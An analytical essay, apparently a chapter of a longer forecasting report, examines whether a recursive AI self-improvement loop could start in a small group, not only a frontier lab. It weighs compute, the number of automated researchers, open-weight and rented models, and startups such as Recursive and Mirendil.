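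Muon's benefit may be smaller than in the speedrun. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) compared ten optimizers after tuning each one carefully. Muon and similar methods trained models with 100 million parameters about 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. METR, by contrast, gives Muon as an example of an innovation whose benefits could grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared two older optimizers and found that the gap between them hardly changed with model size. So even for optimizers, there is no general rule for predicting the gain on a large model from the gain on a small one.

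If an improvement helps less as models get larger, a small group that discovers it would overestimate how much it had helped the frontier labs. The group could still use it on its own models, where it helps most. This matters if the feedback loop can run on fairly small models. If the loop needs a frontier-quality model, improvements that work only on small models won't do much to start it.

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A useful method can also fail in small experiments. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is no success to reward. A group that tried it only on very small models might have abandoned one of the most important advances of recent years. Forethought cites studies in which small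 models stopped improving much sooner than large ones, but considers the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

Some kinds of improvement are much cheaper to test than others. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they know how well a new pretraining method works at frontier scale. Changes made after pretraining, or to how a finished model runs, can be much cheaper to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to contribute most where checking is cheap, so a small group with many automated researchers would probably progress fastest there. However, some of those gains are tightly limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

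### Predicting large runs from small ones

A group doesn't have to test an idea at full size if it can predict the result from small runs, as OpenAI did for some of GPT-4's properties. Researchers train a series of small models with each method, fit a curve relating performance to compute (a scaling law), and extend that curve to larger amounts of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues' study supports this approach. They detected the Transformer's steeper improvement in final experiments that took three days on eight older chips. Someone comparing the two designs at a single small size would have missed most of the Transformer's advantage, but the difference in slope was already measurable at small scale.

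How small an experiment can be and still reveal a better method depends on how fast the method's advantage grows with compute. Suppose a new method's advantage grows as fast as the Transformer's did, and the method is ten times as efficient as the old one at a frontier lab's scale. At 1% of that scale, it would be 2.8 times as efficient, still easy to notice, but at 0.01% it would be slightly worse than the old method. A group working at that size would have to notice that the new method improved faster with scale, and trust the trend enough to keep going. Forethought argues that developers with more compute need less skill to recognise a scale-dependent improvement, because they see a larger gain.

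Fitted curves can also be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues derived their 2020 rule from a scaling law, and later researchers traced its error partly to the small models behind it. The flawed rule and its replacement work about equally well at about 10^20 operations, according to Forethought, but the gap reaches a factor of 10 or more at frontier scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their own curves might change if someone found better training settings for LSTMs. They could use settings that other researchers had refined over years, but nobody has done that work for a new idea.

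Davidson is optimistic about such extrapolation, but Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading lab can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal scale-dependent gains without a full training run. This is a strong argument that the labs have an advantage over academics and hobbyists, but a much weaker one when the competitor is a startup that can rent a few hundred chips. If experiments of that size are enough, the startup can confirm ideas too, though a frontier lab can confirm many more at once.

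### Who profits from an idea

A scale-invariant improvement makes training more efficient by the same proportion at every budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that when progress is scale-dependent, the gain in capability may be much larger at larger budgets. If so, a small group that published a scale-dependent improvement would help the frontier labs more than itself.

A smaller developer could keep its idea secret, but the labs can do the same with theirs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that innovations may not spread beyond frontier companies, either because the companies keep them secret or because the innovations work only with a company's own models and hardware. Smaller developers would then catch up more slowly, though they would still gain from whatever progress the field shared.

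DeepSeek was far from a small startup, but its success suggests that a developer can benefit from ideas that work best at scale without having the largest budget. Josephson reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth as many chip-hours as that of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, on less powerful chips. Josephson thinks the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. DeepSeek had developed several of the model's innovations itself.

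Scale-dependence is also a problem for the frontier labs, because a lab with a fixed stock of chips can't make its algorithms more valuable by training larger models. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while training runs were growing, but would have doubled only every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer. For this reason, Epoch AI considers an explosion less likely than it did before, though it doesn't rule one out.

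Forethought raises the possibility that larger budgets will make whole groups of methods worthwhile for the first time, so a lab that starts with a very large amount of compute might find many more improvements than past experience suggests. One reader of a forum post, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, thought the results made a software-only explosion unlikely or slow. Another replied that if two changes had produced nearly all the progress, nobody could know what a third might do. Two examples are too few to settle the disagreement.

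### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Epoch AI suggests repeating the ablations with much larger training runs and measuring how much progress comes from data and from work done after pretraining. The larger runs would directly test whether the trend that Gundlach and colleagues found below 10^18 operations continues. In another inexpensive test, researchers could take the training program from each speedrun record, use it on models ten and a hundred times as large, and see which improvements still work.

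Researchers could test whether scarce compute prevents discoveries by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of compute and then trying each team's best ideas on the same large model. AI agents would make this easier, because every team could consist of copies of the same agent. If the ideas from teams with few chips worked as well on the large model as the other teams' ideas, the frontier labs' advantage in experiment compute would matter much less than people who emphasize it believe.

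Testing an idea at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, so only a few companies can do it. Those companies already have much of the evidence on whether small-scale results hold up, since they try ideas on small models before committing to large runs. A company could publish how many of its promising small-scale results held up at frontier scale, and how much of the gain remained, without revealing the ideas.

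## How many automated researchers a lab can run, and how good they are

Automated researchers run on the same chips as the experiments they design, so the size of a company's cluster also limits how many researchers it can run. But even a group with a thousandth of a future frontier lab's chips might run a few hundred. Whether that group could compete depends on how much the lab gains from having many more researchers, and on whether the lab's researchers are better.

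### Counting the copies

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that OpenBrain can run 200,000 copies. They assume that it gives 5% of about 10 million H100-equivalents to AI researchers and that each copy produces about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Each copy therefore needs 2.5 H100-equivalents. Together, the copies count as 50,000 agents working 30 times faster than the best human researcher, so each copy does the work of 7.5 researchers of that quality.

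The table applies the same ratios to smaller clusters and to two of Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. Every row assumes OpenBrain's 2027 model, so the rows for real companies show how many automated researchers their chips could support with that model, not how many the companies had.

| Organisation | H100-equivalents | 5% share | Copies | Equivalent in top human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
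| OpenBrain, 2027 | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Group with 1% of OpenBrain's chips | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Group with 0.1% of OpenBrain's chips | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 1,500 |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 87,000 | 35,000 | 260,000 |
| SpaceXAI, December 2025 | 615,000 | 31,000 | 12,000 | 92,000 |

A group with 1% of OpenAI's chips at that date could have run about 350 copies, and one with 0.1% about 35.

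OpenAI is roughly on the path that AI 2027 laid out. Dean projected that around the end of 2025 the leading company would have 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world's 18 million, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. However, a lab may not be able to use all the chips counted as its own for research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that some may run products sold by cloud partners, and that the lab may be unable to reassign those.

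A lab can choose a share other than 5%. Dean projects the share rising from 1% in 2024 to 6% in 2027 and stopping there, because more researchers would leave too little compute for experiments. A smaller group with 1% of OpenBrain's chips could instead give half of them to automated researchers. It would then run 20,000 copies, a tenth as many as OpenBrain, rather than the hundredth it would run at a 5% share. But each copy would have at most 2.5 H100-equivalents for experiments, compared with about 17 at OpenBrain if OpenBrain gave 35% of its chips to experiments.

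### Trading copies for speed

A company can also run fewer copies faster. To produce each token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, which usually limits its speed. One read can serve many copies, so extra copies take little additional chip time until the memory fills up with each copy's record of its work.

Dean works through an example with a 10-trillion-parameter model on a hypothetical 2027 chip as powerful as 100 H100s. The parameters take up 5 of the chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory, and most of the rest holds records for 440 copies, each running at 45 tokens a second. Spreading the model over ten chips and running only ten copies raises the speed of each to 1,350 tokens a second. A thousand chips could therefore run either 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 copies that are 30 times faster but together produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens.

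A group with ten of these chips would have to choose between 4,400 slow copies and 10 fast ones. This is a serious disadvantage if research depends more on fast thinking than on the number of copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland say OpenBrain might also have a few specialised chips that run a small number of copies at up to 2,000 tokens a second.

Memory also sets a minimum cluster size. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model would need about 56 H100s to hold its parameters. A hobbyist would struggle to get that many, but a startup could easily rent them. Dean also expects the best model to shrink to 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027, which would cut the minimum to about a dozen.

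These population estimates are all rough. Dean's own forecast is 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. His calculation also covers only generating tokens. Research agents that read a lot of code and results would need chips to process that input too, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models the time chips spend on this.

### What OpenAI runs today

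OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed public count of agents working at a real lab. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the human staff's working time. Since 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, OpenAI had roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. AI 2027's definition of a superhuman coder requires 30 agents per researcher, each 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

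An hour of an agent's running time is also worth less than an hour of a good researcher's time. In the six months before the report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents spent most of their effort on code, technical help and monitoring runs, and very little on high-level planning.

Median agent use in OpenAI's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. If use kept doubling every month, the approximate rate given in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. OpenAI's computing power grew only fourfold in 2025, so this pace can't last long unless agents come to need far less computing power.

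In August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) was reporting daily bills of up to $23,000. A startup with 20 researchers could match the median use per person for about $3 million a year (250 working days), and the top tenth's for about $35 million. So a well-funded startup can already buy as much AI labour per person as most of OpenAI's researchers use. But it can't match OpenAI's total use, and it can buy only models that are on sale.

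### Why neither more copies nor wider ability is enough

Most economic models of an intelligence explosion measure research effort in a single unit, so in these models enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

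Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research output one unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. Multiplying efficiency by the number of chips gives X, the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers. Getting better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency in this model, because one excellent attempt at a task can be worth several adequate ones.

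The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. If L is the number of human researchers, total research capacity can't exceed either of these limits:

- L + X, the total labour available
- L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), the most that people can support while they still do the remaining tasks

A software intelligence explosion requires AI to become more efficient and to take on new tasks. If AI takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Total labour then stays fixed while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do any new tasks, the company gets ever more automated researchers, but they end up waiting for people to do the rest.

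The table uses Tadepalli's formula, with his central value of 0.61 for σ, to show when a large population of automated researchers helps. It gives research capacity as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

| AI labour per unit of human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 | 315 | 7,800 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

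When AI can do half of research tasks, a hundred times more AI labour raises research capacity by less than a tenth. When it can do 99% of them, the same increase raises capacity 77-fold. A frontier lab's huge population of automated researchers therefore adds far more once people do almost none of the work than while they still do much of it. Capacity also depends on the number of human researchers. With half of the tasks automated, a startup with 20 human researchers could never do the work of more than about 120, however many chips it rented.

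To see whether an explosion is plausible, Tadepalli estimates how much efficiency and the limit that the remaining human tasks impose each rise when cumulative research effort doubles. Both must more than double. His central estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency, barely above the threshold, and 3.45 for the human-task limit, well above it.

The efficiency estimate is based partly on the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. He combines this rate with three slower estimates based on training, then compares the result with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold a year. He measures capability by the length of the tasks AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every 131 days.

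Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. In 80% of the simulations, efficiency does worse against its threshold than capability does against its own. So growth in the effective number of automated researchers is the more doubtful part of the loop, even for a frontier lab.

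The model leaves out experiment compute, so the largest numbers in the table are far too optimistic if thousands of extra researchers need chips to test their ideas. The model also never reaches full automation, and it treats superhuman research taste as just another gain in efficiency.

### Limits on working in parallel

A second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing, whereas a second car factory can double output. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that economists' models of automated research overlook this problem at very large scale. The models allow for some duplication, but assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell thinks the speed of progress has a ceiling at any given moment, however many researchers there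 are. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try changes, see the results and try again.

He calls the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining research "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's system for running teams of agents as an example. Research can use only as many workers as these tools can keep usefully busy. After full automation, there are three possibilities:

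- If the tools improve at least as fast as the research population grows, the usual models of an explosion still apply.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than AI technology itself, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

A lab can't avoid waiting for results by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) models to try.

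Copies of one model share blind spots, which also limits what a large population of them can achieve. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually make teams of AI researchers more varied than human teams. New copies can also start with everything their colleagues know, so switching from people to AI might raise the limit a great deal, but only once.

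This ceiling could matter a lot to a smaller group. If the available tools could keep only 5,000 copies usefully busy, OpenBrain would gain nothing from its other 195,000, and a group with 2,000 copies would have 40% of OpenBrain's useful research staff instead of 1%. Nobody knows where the real ceiling is. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and seeing when the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. A lab might also keep its coordination tools secret, which would give it a higher ceiling than everyone else.

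A lab with more copies than it can coordinate could run fewer of them at higher speed, as in Dean's example. The forum post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives a reason to think this would help. It describes a lab with fewer researchers and much less time than today's labs, but the same total compute. Anyone who expects that lab to make much less progress than today's labs should also expect a large population of very fast researchers to make much more. Limits on how many copies can work in parallel would therefore shrink the frontier lab's advantage without removing it.

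Improvements also take time to produce a better model. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses R for the ratio of the extra research productivity from an improvement to the rise in difficulty it causes. If R is above 1, gains build on each other. When a developer does a very large amount of research at once, the growth rate of those gains approaches ln(R) divided by the length of the development cycle. With R at 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can't double faster than every six months, however many researchers the lab runs.

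Burtsev also shows that gains can compound across a group of organisations even when they wouldn't within any one of them. Suppose two developers each get a ratio of 0.7 from their own work and another 0.4 from the other's improvements. The total of 1.1 is enough for acceleration. Several medium-sized research populations that share their results could therefore start a loop that none of them could sustain alone.

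### Models that outsiders can't use

A frontier lab can use its newest model for research before anyone outside can buy it. Mink suggests in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access and large inference budgets could reinforce each other. The lab would use a better model to build the next one while its competitors were still working with an older version. If the lab delayed a release for safety reasons but kept using the model internally, its lead would grow.

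A lab can't always use its best model freely, though. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI's researchers moved most of that compute to other models, so the restriction reduced their access to their strongest model more than it reduced their computing power.

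How much a better model helps depends on whether it speeds up existing work or makes new tasks possible. A 1.8-times speed-up, like the one in METR's fine-tuning experiment, would be a valuable lead in the middle of a race, but a competitor could make it up with more labour if the work divides well. A model that can do tasks no earlier model could is much harder to replace with extra copies of an older one.

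OpenAI's agents are still much better at some research tasks than others, so a gap between its internal and public models can matter. Udinmwen reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. If OpenAI had an internal model that could do this coding reliably, outsiders using the public model would still need people to do it, and running more copies of that model wouldn't help much.

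### Numbers compared with quality

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that 30 times as many workers would make progress three times as fast. If the same pattern held for a hundredfold difference, the larger population would make progress about 4.4 times as fast, with a range from 1.7 to 11. That 4.4-fold gain is smaller than the roughly sixfold gain that the researchers they surveyed expected from raising a whole staff from the company's median level to its best.

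Both numbers are guesses, and the gap between public and internal models may be smaller than the gap between a median researcher and the best. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* also suggests that progress may not grow in proportion to the number of researchers. It says a vast automated workforce might only double yearly efficiency gains, or raise them by a fifth, because human researchers may already have been finding most of the practical improvements. But the article offers no measurements and assumes that people still supply the best research ideas.

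The number of automated researchers and their quality also make each other more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI capability and inference compute to interact strongly, as in Tadepalli's formula.

Frontier labs therefore probably benefit more from the quality of their automated researchers at the start of an explosion, while people still do important parts of the work, and more from the number they can run later on. The quality advantage is also easier to lose, because a competitor that obtains a lab's best model matches its quality at once but would still have to buy or rent the chips to run as many researchers.

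## Starting from open, rented or copied models

A group outside the leading labs can get a capable model by downloading open weights, paying for access, distilling a rival's outputs or using stolen weights. Each route gives the group automated researchers without the cost of training them, but not the chips it needs to test ideas or train a successor. Most routes also provide a model that is already some months old.

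### What each route supplies

The leading open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone who downloads it can run as many copies as their chips allow, train it further, and keep using it whatever Moonshot later decides. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it has 3 trillion parameters. By the ratio in Dean's example, holding them in memory would take about 17 H100s, which a startup can easily rent. Moonshot made the model by further training Kimi K3, which it had released in July, so another group with enough chips and skill could have tried the same.

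The downloader mostly lacks compute. Even the Chinese companies that make many of the best open-weight models are short of it. About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model may also get a less capable model than the best closed ones. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, and the October edition of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarises the results. Open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, while the best closed models handled coding and data analysis fairly well. But closed models also fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results, which are central to AI research, so paying for one in October would not have solved that problem.

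A company that pays for access to a model doesn't need its own chips to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Each of OpenBrain's automated researchers produces 400 tokens a second. Buying that many from Kimi would cost about $126,000 a year, so buying as many tokens as 200 copies produce would cost about $25 million, or $50 million with Opus 5.5. Input tokens would cost extra, and neither model is as good as OpenBrain's. Still, a well-funded startup could afford this and keep all of its own chips for experiments.

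A paying customer has much less control over a model than someone who downloads one. The lab decides which models to sell, how much each customer can use them, and whether to close an account. The customer also doesn't get the parameters, so it can use the model to do research but not as the starting point for a better model.

Distillation gets around part of this by putting some of a stronger model's abilities into an open-weight model that the group controls. The stronger model's answers can be cheap, since ten billion tokens from Opus 5.5 would cost about $200,000. Labs try to prevent distillation by forbidding customers to train competing models on the labs' outputs, and OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning so that rivals can't train on it. OpenAI has still accused DeepSeek of training on its outputs. Distillation also takes chips and skill, and a group can't distil a model that nobody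 outside the lab can query.

A thief who stole a model's weights, as in AI 2027, could get an unreleased model with its full capabilities, but would still need chips to run many copies and train a successor.

All of these routes also leave out much of the original developer's know-how. A model's parameters don't include the records of failed experiments or the code the lab used to train it. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report suggest that such knowledge would be valuable to rivals.

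### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed models. Raschka calculated this by taking its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Several major open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

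Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was then Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. The comparison predates the release of Kimi's weights.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones also depends on the length of the task. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model from June. It matched a closed model released four months earlier on narrow cybersecurity tasks, but only one released seven months earlier on longer exercises. AI research consists largely of long tasks, so a general benchmark might overstate how close open-weight models are to replacing a lab's automated researchers.

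Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to published questions.

The gap in months between open and closed models doesn't measure how much worse research with an open model would be. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's general capability index. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point raises productivity by 9%, so eight points would make researchers with the closed model about twice as productive as those with the open one. In Greenblatt's formula, halving labour while keeping the same chips makes software progress about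 a third slower, while having 1% of the chips with the same labour makes it 87% slower.

So for a small group, having few chips probably matters much more than having an older model. This could change if the newer model can do an essential part of research that the older one can't do at all, because the 9% figure is an average over many small gains.

All of these gaps start from a closed model's public release, so they leave out the time its developer had already been using it. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners 13 days before its public release, and its own staff must have had it even earlier. If a lab used each new model for two months before selling it, a group using Kimi would be five months behind the lab's researchers, not three. If the lab never released a model, the true gap would keep growing, but the measured gap wouldn't include that growth.

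### Companies founded to build self-improving AI

Startups that want to automate AI research raised over $5 billion from investors between the start of 2026 and mid-October, according to Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. This includes $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder David Silver helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and $1 billion for Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, formerly chief scientist at Google DeepMind, co-founded. Anthropic alone spent about twice the startups' total on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

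Recursive, whose founders include former research leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, came out of secrecy in May, having raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. In July it committed $410 million to a multi-year computing contract with Amazon. Recursive had about 25 employees at the time, according to *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026), and it described the contract as the smallest of its kind that it would sign. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, said the company cared less about headcount than about "agent count".

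Recursive has published results from a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and chooses what to try next. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) covers three benchmarks:

- On NanoChat, the task is to train the best small language model possible in five minutes on one chip. Recursive's system found a program that reached a given quality about 1.3 times as fast as the best one from a public project involving dozens of people and hundreds of their agents.
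- On the NanoGPT speedrun, it cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
- On a set of 235 small programs that run on AI chips, it closed 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated limit of the hardware.

In another NanoChat run, the system started from a plain Transformer and still beat the public project's best result. Recursive acknowledges that the underlying models may have already learned many of the techniques, so the system may not have rediscovered them independently.

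These improvements to AI software are real but small. The speedrun record fell by about 2.8%. If METR's estimate of 16 hours of human work per 1% still held at 80 seconds, the improvement was worth a little over a week of one person's work. Recursive chose benchmarks with quick experiments and clear scores, which it said suit automated research well. The results therefore don't show how the system would do when an experiment takes weeks and its outcome is hard to interpret.

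Mirendil is trying to sell automated AI research. It raised $1 billion in November 2026, reportedly at a $5 billion valuation (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research*, 2026). Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, previously co-led an Anthropic team that aimed to build an AI scientist. The company's main result is Mirendil-Base, a coding model that one researcher and a group of agents pretrained from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of compute. Mirendil (2026) calls the model competitive and concludes that team size no longer limits what a team can build.

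The researcher still chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, while the agents ran the experiments. So Mirendil has good evidence that agents can replace much of a pretraining team, but not that they can replace the person who directs it. For a self-improvement loop, Mirendil would need its own model to be good enough to run the agents that build its successor.

Huxiu reported that no company had closed the self-improvement loop by October, and that even Recursive had produced no verifiable results. The claim about Recursive seems too harsh, since the company published material from its benchmark runs for others to inspect. But nobody outside these companies has seen one of their systems make itself better at AI research and then use that gain to make the next improvement faster.

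### Whether a rented cluster refutes the argument

Recursive's spending supports the premise that fast software progress needs a lot of compute. The company could have hired hundreds of researchers with its money but put nearly two-thirds of it into computing. In Amazon (2026), Socher said the contract would allow research on a scale that "very few teams in the world are capable of".

But the contract is tiny by a frontier lab's standards. Anthropic spent that much about every four days in the third quarter. If Recursive paid $2.50 an hour for each H100 and the contract lasted three years, it could run about 6,000 continuously, less than 0.4% of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

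If Recursive's research visibly accelerated on its own using 6,000 chips, starting the loop would take only a few hundred million dollars, which many other organisations can raise.

Suppose instead that Recursive had to raise tens of billions of dollars and rent several hundred thousand chips before its research sped up sharply. The argument about compute would still hold, but the argument about which companies to watch would fail, because the explosion would have happened in a company that nobody counted as a frontier lab in 2026. Saying that Recursive had become a frontier lab by then would make it true by definition that an explosion happens only in frontier labs.

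The companies that own the chips strongly influence which of these happens. Recursive rents its computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, and its investors include Google's venture arm and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Google has also invested in Mirendil. A startup with a promising result might therefore get more chips quickly, but only if a large supplier had spare ones and preferred the startup to its existing customers.

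Small clusters are already enough for some research on automated research. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from the startup Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs in which 18 frontier models worked on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Each run used eight H200 chips (a later version of the H100) for up to eight days, so the total was at most equivalent to about 27 chips running for a year. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI's comparable test used a single H100 for less than a day. A small company can therefore study these systems without access to a lab's cluster, although a lab could easily run a bigger test, so the comparison doesn't mean that Prime Intellect is ahead.

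### Agents that improve their own tools

Some people think recursive self-improvement is already happening, and not only in frontier labs. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to improving models, while others require full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that developers have for years used older models to help write the code for newer ones.

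An agent can also improve its own scaffolding while the model inside it stays the same. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent from Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, and researchers at the University of British Columbia. It edits its own program, for example by adding better file-editing tools, then tests each new version on programming problems and keeps a collection of versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Four of the paper's co-authors work at Recursive, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of Recursive's investors.

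If this counts as self-improvement, it isn't limited to frontier labs. The agent needs access to a good model and enough compute to test its changes, but it doesn't need to train anything. The improvement also feeds back to some extent, because an agent that gets better at coding should get better at editing its own code.

But the Darwin Gödel Machine did not show self-sustaining acceleration, because its score on a fixed set of problems could rise without each round of changes making the next one more productive. An unchanged model also limits how much the agent can gain from better tools. A better file editor probably won't help much if the model can't judge which experiment is worth running. At some point the agent would have to improve the model too, which would take chips for training.

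Socher also seems to want a stricter definition of recursive self-improvement. In a talk with the same title as Recursive's article, Socher (2026) distinguishes self-improving research systems from short optimisation runs on tasks such as NanoChat. By that standard, the NanoChat result alone doesn't qualify.

### Whether the leader pulls away

A three-month lag puts a group much further behind when the leader is moving quickly. If the leader moves at ten times the ordinary pace, a group three months behind is missing 30 months of ordinary progress, roughly the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

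The table follows a group that is three months behind when the leader suddenly becomes ten times as fast. In one case the group makes the same jump three months later, and in the other it continues at the ordinary pace. The last column gives the lag in the slow case as Raschka would measure it, which is the time since the leader was where the group is now.

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap if the group speeds up three months later (months of ordinary progress) | Gap if it never speeds up (months of ordinary progress) | Measured lag if it never speeds up (months) |
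|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| 6 | 30 | 57 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 30 | 111 | 11.1 |

For the first three months, the measured lag stays the same even though the gap in capability grows tenfold, because the group is still reaching levels that the leader passed before it sped up. A steady three-month lag in benchmark results is therefore weak evidence that the leaders aren't pulling away. It would take a few more months of data to tell whether the group was following at the new speed or had fallen behind for good.

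Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that self-improvement could turn a temporary American lead over China into a lasting one. But the leader's progress can also help its rivals. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A rival that gets hold of GPT-8 can use it to build GPT-9 without paying for the research behind GPT-7 and GPT-8. The more of the research the models do, the more a rival gains from a copy of the latest one.

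A leading lab that wanted to stop competitors from using its models for AI research could keep the best ones for itself and sell weaker or more specialised ones. It could also limit each customer's usage, which would make it hard to run thousands of automated researchers on a rented model. Nobody has shown that a lab could reliably stop a model on general sale from helping with competitors' AI research, since much of that work looks like ordinary programming. Withholding the model is more effective, but the lab loses revenue that it may need for chips. Withholding would also make distillation and open-weight models less useful to trailing labs, because there would be less to learn from. Today's lag may be short partly because leaders usually sell their best models soon after making them.

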